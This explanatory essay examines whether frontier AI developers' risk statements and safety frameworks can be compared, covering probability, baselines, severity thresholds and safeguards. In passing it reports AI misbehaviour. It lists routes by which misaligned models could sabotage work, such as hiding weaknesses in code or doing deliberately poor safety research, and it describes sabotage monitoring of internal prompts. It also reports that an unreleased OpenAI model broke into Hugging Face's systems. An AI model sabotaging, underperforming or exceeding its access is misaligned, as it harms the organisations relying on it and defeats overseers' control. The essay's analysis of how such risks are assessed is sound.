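# Comparable Probability Statements in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

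## What AI developers publish about risk, and why readers compare it

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish judgements about how likely those models are to contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into critical computer systems. These judgements, whether in words or numbers, are called risk statements. Regulators, customers and researchers compare them, so they need to know whether "very low" means the same thing from one company to another and from one year to the next.

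Two statements from 2026 show the difficulty. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its Claude models "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

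The wording does not settle which company described the greater danger. Anthropic rated the chance of an outcome after allowing for its own safeguards. OpenAI described what a model might be able to do, which does not imply that anyone will come to harm. "Cannot rule out" also fits almost any probability, whether 3% or 90%. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. If OpenAI is right about the safeguards, the remaining risk from Astra could be either lower or higher than that from a model whose developer calls the risk very low.

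### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Risk statements appear mainly in three kinds of document, and the developers write all three themselves.

A safety framework is a developer's policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each kind of risk it tracks. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

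A system card (the older term is model card) accompanies a particular model and gives its test results and the developer's safety judgements. A risk report covers more ground. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under the current version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report covers all the company's publicly available models and the riskier ones it runs only internally, and considers capabilities and safeguards together to assess the overall level of risk. Anthropic's own specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic aims to get outside review but must do so only in certain cases, chiefly when a report covers models able to automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic says on its policy page that these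 reports "quantify risk", although the four headline ratings in the February report are all phrases rather than numbers.

OpenAI's August statement was a notice on its website that applied one threshold from the framework to one unfinished model, and it belongs to none of the three types. OpenAI left the detailed test results for the system card. Comparing the statement with Anthropic's rating means comparing an early warning about one model with a considered judgment about a whole company's activities.

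The risk report is the newest of the three types. Anthropic (2025) piloted it with a long assessment of sabotage risk from a single model, Claude Opus 4. Frameworks date from two years earlier. ARC Evals, a research group later renamed METR, developed the idea, and Anthropic (2023) thanked the group in the first version of its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December. Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks that state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", according to the UK government's announcement. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

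Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had not. The twelve frameworks follow no common template. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. xAI and Magic rely more than the others on numerical benchmark scores, while NVIDIA and Cohere put more emphasis on risks tied to particular uses. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

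### Risk, probability, calibration and confidence

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and multiplying the two gives the expected harm. A one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills a million both give one expected death. Expected harm is useful for ranking risks, though many people would reasonably fear the second accident more. Readers cannot calculate even the expected harm from a statement that gives only the probability or only the severity.

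Anthropic used this arithmetic in February to place sabotage among the other threats it assesses. Sabotage does its damage by making some other catastrophe more likely. Suppose that catastrophe has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, so its expected harm is *pH*. Sabotage that raises the probability by half, from *p* to 1.5*p*, adds 0.5*pH*. Anthropic therefore put the expected harm of such sabotage at about half that of the catastrophe itself. This ratio is the same for any *p*, so it is useful for ranking threats but doesn't show how large any of them is.

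Probability has two common meanings. One is a frequency. If 2 in every 100 kettles from a factory are faulty, a randomly chosen kettle has a 2% chance of being faulty, and anyone can check the figure by testing more kettles. The other is a degree of belief about an event that can happen at most once, such as a particular candidate winning the next election. A probability of 70% then describes how strongly someone expects that result, given their evidence. Two sensible people with the same evidence may give different figures, and nobody can rerun the election to check them.

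Developers' documents contain both frequencies and degrees of belief, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI reported in September that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those are frequencies, and OpenAI can run the tests again. Estimating the chance that somebody uses Astra for a severe attack also requires judgements about who would try, how skilled and persistent they would be, and what the other safeguards would catch. There is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on the Claude Opus 4 assessment, the Anthropic speaker gave this as the reason for choosing the more modest name "risk report", since "safety case" implies in many other fields rigorous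 methods based on decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety does not yet have. The headline ratings are therefore degrees of belief, held by people who work for the company under assessment.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts, because one wet day after a 10% forecast is only weak evidence that she is poorly calibrated. Ratings of catastrophic risk can hardly be checked this way. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe were 1 in 100, the chance of a year without one would be 99%, and if it were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 99.999%. A year without a catastrophe therefore barely helps distinguish the two risks, even though one is a thousand times the other and a company might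 call either of them "very low".

Confidence is how well supported a probability judgement is, whatever the probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads would give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. They would also give each player a 50% chance in a tennis match between two people they have never heard of, but a rumour that one had an injured wrist would change that answer. Risk statements include both probability and confidence, sometimes in one phrase. For example, Anthropic's February rating for novel chemical and biological weapons was "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", where "low" describes the risk and "substantial uncertainty" describes the confidence.

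Two parties can also agree on a risk rating but differ in how confident they are in it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and wrote that its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

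### Who compares, and for what decision

Regulators have the most formal use for a comparison. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI (2026) wrote a second framework document in May to show how its practices match both. An official with a dozen frameworks and few inspectors would want to know which developer to question first. At Seoul, 27 countries also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

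Outside reviewers compare what developers publish to grade the companies or to decide which claims deserve a closer test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against one set of criteria and found that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would reach 54%, three times the current median. Vague commitments were a large part of the problem, because they made it hard to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's report card, includes the complaint that frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a different approach. It was a pilot that examined one kind of risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within the same four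 weeks, so one assessor described all four companies in the same terms.

A customer such as a bank or a ministry must choose a supplier and then decide how much of its code and data a model may work with unsupervised. Investors can gain or lose money depending on whether a company releases its next product on time, and a safety judgement can delay a release. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's protections.

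Developers also make these comparisons, and Anthropic's own policy sometimes requires one. The policy allows the company to justify going ahead partly on marginal risk, the risk its systems add to what other developers' models already impose. If it does so while risk across the industry is high, it must set out how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. Where the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Misreading a competitor's risk statement could therefore directly affect a decision to deploy.

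Many readers learn about the ratings second-hand, from accounts that sometimes omit qualifiers. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), a news item on the Claude Opus 4.6 assessment, described the risk as low but not negligible, omitting the "very" before "low". In the *Risk Report* that Anthropic published the same month, "low" and "very low" are separate ratings.

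All these readers compare statements across companies and over time, and the two kinds of comparison go wrong for different reasons. Comparing across companies works only if the companies use words the same way and apply them to similar harms, which nothing currently requires them to do. Comparing over time should be easier, and sometimes is, because a single company is using a single vocabulary. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity and Astra Critical under the same framework, so a reader can conclude that capability rose, but not that the risk to the public did. The same step recurred in November, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical after rating its predecessor High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

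Readers can compare a company's risk ratings over time only if its definitions stay the same. In 2023 Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. It now reserves the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Many events that met the first definition do not meet the second, so "low catastrophic risk" would be an easier claim to make now even if the models had not changed. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, four of them after the February ratings, and in May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, one of the four risks it had rated. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after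 the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Readers therefore have to check whether a definition has changed before they interpret a changed or unchanged rating.

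## The parts of a risk statement that must match before two can be compared

Risk statements with identical wording can differ in more than their definitions. Writing one out in full shows what else can vary. Here is an invented example: "There is a 0.1% to 1% chance that, in the next twelve months, our models with their current safeguards will contribute to an attack that kills more than 10,000 people and would not have happened without the models. Our confidence in this range is low."

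That statement has eight parts: the event (an attack to which the models contribute), its severity (more than 10,000 deaths), the systems covered (all of one company's models), the period (twelve months), the baseline (what would have happened without the models), whether safeguards are counted (they are), the likelihood (0.1% to 1%) and the confidence (low). Anthropic's February rating of sabotage risk, "very low but not negligible", gives only the likelihood. Readers can find most, but not all, of the other parts elsewhere in the company's report.

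### The event and its severity

"Sabotage risk" could mean the chance that a model commits sabotage, or the chance that a catastrophe follows. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic outcomes "substantially enabled" by a model's misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers didn't intend. The report describes eight routes to such an outcome, including inserting hidden weaknesses into code and doing deliberately poor safety research, but none is a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic gave priority to versions of the threat that would cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of catastrophe, such as the 50% increase it also used to rank sabotage against other threats.

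Readers cannot convert that increase into a probability without the starting probability, which Anthropic did not state. The increase adds one chance in 20,000 if the starting probability is 0.01%, and one chance in ten if it is 20%.

Two people who agree on the underlying probabilities can still report very different risks if they rate different events. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and there is a 1% chance that sabotage will raise it to 15%. Someone rating the sabotage would report a 1% risk. Someone rating how much sabotage adds to the chance of catastrophe would multiply 1% by five percentage points and report 0.05%, which is a twentieth as large.

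Severity must also match, because "catastrophic" doesn't refer to a fixed level of harm. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and it addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. A company that used a statute's numerical cut-off would count a different set of events under the same name.

The stakes also vary within Anthropic's own report. It rated the risk from automated research and development "very low", the lowest of its four ratings. The risk is that AI speeds up science and technology so much that it upsets the global balance of power, or that AI systems with dangerous goals use the new technology to cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that the value at stake could be a multiple of that in any of the other three. If harm from automated research and development were half as likely as harm from sabotage but the stakes were three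 times as large, its expected harm would be one and a half times that of sabotage, despite its lower rating.

### The systems covered and the period

Anthropic's February report covers all its models but states a sabotage rating only for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that each of its other models poses similar or less risk, but ten models that each pose a similar risk could together pose nearly ten times as much as one. The total is probably well below that, since many of the other models are weaker or have less access to sensitive systems, but a reader cannot work it out from the rating.

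The rating also doesn't specify a period. It could apply until the next report, for as long as people use the model, or for longer. Older industries avoid this problem by stating a unit of exposure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of how established risk methods apply to advanced AI, gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

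Readers can scale a risk figure up if its unit is stated. At a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, a failure is very unlikely on any one flight, but an airline fleet that flew 30 million hours a year at exactly that limit would have about a 3% chance of such a failure each year.

The calculation is short. If the probability of an event in one unit of exposure is p, the probability that it does not happen in that unit is 1 − p. If the units are independent, meaning that what happens in one has no bearing on the others, the probability that it does not happen in any of n units is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability that it happens at least once is therefore:

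1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. Over five years, or 25 developer-years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. At 0.1% per developer-year, it is about 2.5%. A developer could call its own 1% risk for the coming year "very low", and an official could call the industry's 22% risk over five years alarming, without disagreeing.

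Independence between developers' risks is a strong assumption. Developers use similar training methods and safety tests, so a flaw in one company's approach may well exist in the others'. They may even use the same model. Anthropic expected other leading developers to use Claude Opus 4.6, and one of the eight routes to catastrophe it lists is sabotage by Claude inside a rival company.

Correlation of this kind lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe if the average risk per developer-year stays the same. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone's safety methods share a serious flaw, which makes the risk 10% per developer-year, and a 90% chance that they do not, which makes it zero. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over the 25 developer-years falls from 22% to about 9%. If all 25 always had the same outcome, it would be 1%. However, the catastrophes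 are concentrated in the world with the flaw, where at least one is more than 90% likely and several developers may fail at once.

The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when each year's models are more capable than the last. If each developer's risk started at 0.1% and doubled every year, the five-year total for five independent developers would be about 14% instead of 2.5%. Even an accurate rating of present risk does not establish whether the risk will stay constant or grow.

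### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a developer's systems add to a baseline, and it can differ greatly from absolute risk, which is the total. If an attacker could get equally good help from any of five companies' models, withdrawing one would not reduce the risk, because the attacker would use another. Each company could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the absolute risk from the five models together could be large.

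A model that tampers with its own developer's research does so whether or not a rival's model does the same, so five similar developers would together have roughly five times the sabotage risk of one.

Anthropic measures marginal risk against a baseline of other developers' systems, and defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. It described the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" under both definitions. Both claims can be true only if the phrase covers a range wide enough to include one company's contribution and the several-times-larger risk from an industry of similar companies.

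Anthropic's absolute figure also describes a hypothetical industry in which every developer adopts Anthropic's practices. If some rivals take fewer precautions, the real industry is more dangerous than the one Anthropic rated. The definition is useful for judging whether those practices would be good enough if they were universal, but it does not give the total risk that the public faces.

Other developers choose other baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies measure marginal risk against human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. If a new model gives an attacker slightly more help than its predecessor, which already gave a lot, its marginal risk is small compared with the predecessor but large compared with the world before such models existed. It may be zero compared with a competitor's released model that gives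 even more help. A developer could report any of these three results as "marginal risk".

A moving baseline also creates the danger that Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Absolute risk rises unnoticed across the industry because each developer compares its new model with others that are already risky. If every release is 10% riskier than the one before, each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times the original level.

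European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must bring no more risk than the current state of the art. This baseline also moves, but the rule allows no increase in risk, so small increases cannot add up.

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature but did not count how many developers use each baseline, so their paper supports the claim that practice is inconsistent but does not provide an estimate of how inconsistent it is. They class the problem as a failure to apply existing ideas rather than a gap in the science. That seems right, because a developer could fix much of it by naming its baseline and keeping the same one in its next report.

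### Whether safeguards are counted

Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any protective measures, from residual risk, the level after them. Anthropic's ratings are all of residual risk, but they depend on safeguards to very different degrees.

Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Claude Opus 4.6 knows a lot about biology and chemistry, and the case for a low rating relies on measures such as automated filters that block dangerous requests, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and controls against theft of the model. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" for a different reason: it judged that the model was not capable enough to do most of the work.

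If someone stole the model and ran it without the filters, the weapons risk could rise sharply, while the research risk would hardly change. Nearly identical phrases can therefore describe risks that would differ greatly if the safeguards failed. Readers also need the inherent risk to know how much each risk depends on the safeguards.

Safeguards may also cover only some of the places where people use a model. Inside Anthropic, automated monitors check a sample of at least 10% of most users' prompts to its coding tool for signs of sabotage. For outside customers, such as a bank using Claude, the company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond voluntary reports, so "with safeguards" meant something different for them than for Anthropic itself.

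### Likelihood and confidence

Readers can't be sure what range "very low" covers, and even an exact percentage can mislead them if they miss a condition it depends on. A conditional probability is the chance of an event if something else is true. Anthropic wrote that the worst effects of automated research are "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly everything that human researchers do. It also rated the present risk "very low". These statements are consistent because Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the condition, but they could seem to conflict if quoted separately.

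Anthropic's account of the same threat shows why confidence needs to be stated separately. The company wrote that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A single rating can hide such disagreement. If four assessors put a risk at 0.1% and a fifth puts it at 5%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 1.1%. Two companies whose assessors held these same views could publish figures that differ tenfold only because one reported the median and the other the mean.

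### Dario Amodei's 25% and his company's "very low"

In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was a 25% chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly". Five months later, Anthropic rated all four catastrophic risks it assessed as low or very low. Amodei approves the company's risk reports, so a disagreement between colleagues does not convincingly explain the gap.

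Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that an interviewer on stage asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, leaving no room for a middling outcome, which suggests a rough division of the future rather than a careful estimate of one event. Mint took "really, really badly" to include the destabilisation of society and severe misuse of AI as well as existential threats.

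The table fills in the eight parts for his remark and for the sabotage rating.

| Part | Amodei, September 2025 | Anthropic on sabotage, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The future of AI goes "really, really badly" | A catastrophe that a model's misaligned actions substantially enabled |
| Severity | Not defined | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
| Systems | AI in general, from all developers | Claude Opus 4.6, with other Claude models judged similar or less risky |
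| Period | Not stated | Not stated, but the rating describes current risk |
| Baseline | Total risk | Marginal and hypothetical absolute, with the same phrase for both |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Counted |
| Likelihood | 25% | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Confidence | Not stated | No separate statement for the overall rating |

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the statements cover different systems and periods. Amodei was talking about every developer's AI, including models that did not yet exist. Suppose his 25% covered ten years and came entirely from five equally risky, independent developers. The formula for combined exposure then gives each developer a risk of just under 0.6% per year. That figure would cover every way AI could go badly, of which sabotage is only one. A company might well describe its own share for the coming year as very low but not negligible.

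Different conditions may account for more of the gap. In September 2026 Amodei told CNN that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express, but now preferred to say that the future forks, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*. He said the chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right paths and could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones. He objected that a single percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", as International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* also reported. But a single percentage is compatible with conditional ones. If the good and bad paths were equally likely and carried risks of 1% and 49%, the overall risk would be 25%.

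The baseline differs too. According to the summary published with the transcript of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei put the probability of civilisation collapsing at 10% to 25% in June 2026 and argued that Anthropic's actions lower it more than they raise it. On that view, Anthropic's net marginal risk is negative. The February ratings count only the harm Anthropic's systems might add, and the report discusses the company's benefits separately. "Marginal risk" can therefore be net or gross, and its sign may depend on which one a company means.

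Some of the gap remains. Five developers, each with a risk of just under 0.6% a year, would together have a risk of nearly 3% a year. Few people would call that chance of global catastrophe very low, yet Anthropic used "very low" for the sabotage risk from a whole industry of companies like itself. To hold both views, Amodei would have to think that most of the 25% comes from less careful rivals, from later and more capable models, or from dangers other than sabotage. Any of these is plausible, and his concern about the pace of the industry fits the first two. But he has not divided the 25% among them in his reported remarks, and Anthropic has not said what number "very low" stands for.

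The 25% may also be less precise than it looks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that inside AI companies a figure such as 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The same article reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. His statement is more complete because it names both the event and the period, so another researcher could give a comparable estimate. Amodei's 25% is larger, but it covers a wider range of outcomes over an unstated time, so it does not show that he is more worried than Hubinger.

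## How current frameworks word likelihood and harm

A developer's risk tolerance is the greatest risk it says it will accept. SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies' risk management, read twelve safety frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found no developer that stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. Most companies instead describe what a model can do, how much it would help an attacker, or whether the safeguards are adequate.

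### What each company has written

The Anthropic wording below comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with Californian and European law.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it plans to change its Preparedness Framework. The announcement came after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite already in progress. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify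 these practices". Its *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among the items dated 7 October to 9 November, so the April 2025 text appears to be the latest.

For Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon, the table gives wording from 2025 as quoted in two reviews, and the companies may have revised it since. The reviews are one by SaferAI and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A dash means that neither review quotes wording on the point.

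| Developer and date | Harm named | Severity figure | Likelihood wording | Baseline | Test for "safe enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | None in general; for novel weapons, "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | Attackers "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm | For novel weapons, the best AI models "as of 2023" | "A strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to do so |
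| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "Severe harm" | Death or grave injury of "thousands of people", or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Tools "available in 2021" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | "Severe harm" | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Abilities that "could meaningfully increase risk of severe harm" | Tools "available in 2021" | Residual risk "within acceptable levels" |
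| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Severe harm"; "a mass casualty event" | – | "Heightened risk" | – | For misalignment, no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" |
| Meta, 2025 | "Catastrophic outcomes", including large-scale fraud | – | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Publicly available research or tools | Risk reduced to "moderate levels" |
| xAI, 2025 | Attacks with weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | "More than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" | – | – | May shut a system down if risks are "material and unjustifiable" |
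| Amazon, 2025 | "Severe risks" | – | "Material uplift" that lets a non-expert "reliably" make and use a weapon | "Other publicly available research or tools" | Aims to "not expose critical capabilities" that could create severe risks |

The severity figures differ enough that the same event can meet some and not others. A chemical attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's figure and the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It would fall short of the figure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is in the thousands of deaths, and probably of Anthropic's definition too. OpenAI's two figures differ by a factor of at least 40 in deaths and 200 in dollars. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because one of them follows the law. Anyone who reads "severe harm" in an OpenAI statement therefore needs to know which document the company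 was applying.

No entry in the likelihood column contains a number, and several do not describe likelihood. For example, "material uplift" describes how much help a model gives, which is only one factor in whether harm follows.

### Descriptions of what a model can do

Most thresholds describe a model's ability. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, lists things a model can do to well-defended systems. The Frontier Model Forum says such thresholds are appealing because developers can measure an ability more easily than a risk. It also acknowledges that they measure danger less directly than thresholds set in terms of likelihood or severity.

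A capability threshold commits the developer to act, usually by adding safeguards or assessing the model further, once the model has a specified capability. It sets no limit on the chance of harm, which also depends on who tries to misuse the model and what stops them. The Forum notes that an attacker with good instructions for a biological weapon would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials.

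Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capable group tries to use a model for an attack in a given year, a 2% chance that it gets past the safeguards if it tries, and a 10% chance that the attack then succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the safeguards were weaker and the group had a 20% chance of getting past them, the chance of a successful attack would be 1%, even though the model's capability level would be the same.

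Shared labels can make these thresholds look more alike than they are. In the wording the Forum collected in May 2025, both Microsoft and OpenAI had a Critical level for biological threats. A model reached Microsoft's if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person making a known weapon. OpenAI set a higher threshold, requiring the model either to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or to complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human help. A model that helped untrained people make a known weapon could be Critical at Microsoft and only High at OpenAI. OpenAI used the same description in its 2026 document, where it called the level Tier 3.

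Some capability thresholds are precise enough to compare. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automated research, compared with the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one and multiply the scale by 81.

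OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, as the SaferAI graders quote it, is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This fivefold speedup is measured from the 2024 pace, while the other company's twofold speedup is measured from the ordinary pace of progress, so the two multiples can't be compared directly. If ordinary progress were already two and a half times as fast as in 2024, doubling it would give five times the 2024 pace, and the two thresholds would roughly coincide. Readers can do this calculation because both companies named a quantity and a baseline, although neither figure is a probability of harm.

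### "Significant", "meaningful" and "material"

Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' biological thresholds were mostly variations on one idea: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. Developers described the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining the word.

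The Forum concluded that each developer must judge for itself how much uplift is acceptable, and that this subjectivity may make it harder to set "consistent and reliably comparable safety benchmarks" across organisations. It suggested that developers agree on what "significant" means. The criticism is more persuasive because it comes from the developers' own industry body, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But the Forum based its paper on expert discussions and did not measure how differently its members use "significant".

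Two honest readings could differ widely. Suppose that, of every 1,000 untrained people who tried to make a certain weapon, 1 would succeed without AI and 3 would succeed with it. Tripling the success rate sounds significant, but adding two successes per 1,000 attempts may not. For an easier weapon, a rise from 100 successes per 1,000 attempts to 150 is only a 50% increase, yet it adds 50 successes. A company that compares ratios would worry more about the first case, while one that counts extra successes would worry more about the second.

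The choice of baseline can also change the result. OpenAI compares a model with tools from 2021, whereas Amazon compared it with what is publicly available now. If 1% of novices would succeed with 2021 tools, 4% with today's public tools and 6% with the new model, the new model makes success six times as likely by OpenAI's method and 1.5 times as likely by Amazon's. The Forum sees a case for both. A fixed year prevents dangerous abilities from looking ordinary as public tools improve, but it may become too rigid as the surrounding risks change.

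Developers also differ in how they describe the skill of the person the model is helping. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft gave a science or engineering education as an example of a "medium-skilled" person. The same graduate could be a novice to OpenAI and medium-skilled to Microsoft, so the two companies could describe the same test result differently.

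Meta's biological thresholds, as the Forum quotes them, do not require a judgment about how much uplift is significant. One threshold is whether small groups with low or moderate skill "can consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols. This is closer to a measurable success rate, but Meta gave no rate, so it is unclear whether a group that succeeded in six attempts out of ten would count as consistent.

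Anthropic now uses a word of degree to describe likelihood itself. It recommends that developers show that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing a model. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know than a statement about uplift, because it covers the likelihood of harm and not only how much the model helps an attacker. However, a reader still cannot tell whether a rise from 1% to 1.5% would be significant.

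All these words commit a developer to act once it judges the uplift or the increase large enough. Outsiders can dispute that judgement but cannot easily show that the developer has broken its promise.

### "Sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable"

Developers use other terms to describe when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", and that it allows for "appropriate safety margins", but it gives no number for either. A developer that accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and one that accepts 1 in a million could both truthfully call their models acceptable.

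OpenAI may have numbers that it does not publish. In the same document, it says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is still developing a way to do this for harmful manipulation. But the document's risk tiers describe what models can do, without giving the probabilities. An outsider can use them to compare OpenAI's capability levels with another company's, but not its estimates of harm.

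OpenAI promises to document why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail, drawing on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts where available and appropriate. A regulator could ask to see that document and check whether any of those conditions have arisen. This makes "acceptable" more useful than the word would be on its own, though mainly to people with access to the document.

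OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened the requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. SaferAI's graders gave OpenAI 75%, the highest mark of any developer, for its qualitative goals for safeguards against misuse. These include resisting users' tricks, detecting harmful use and restricting some abilities to trusted users. But neither OpenAI nor any other developer said how often its safeguards may fail, and none scored above 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds.

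The standard may also depend on competitors. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. The meaning of "sufficient" could therefore change after a competitor's release, even if OpenAI's model and tests stayed the same.

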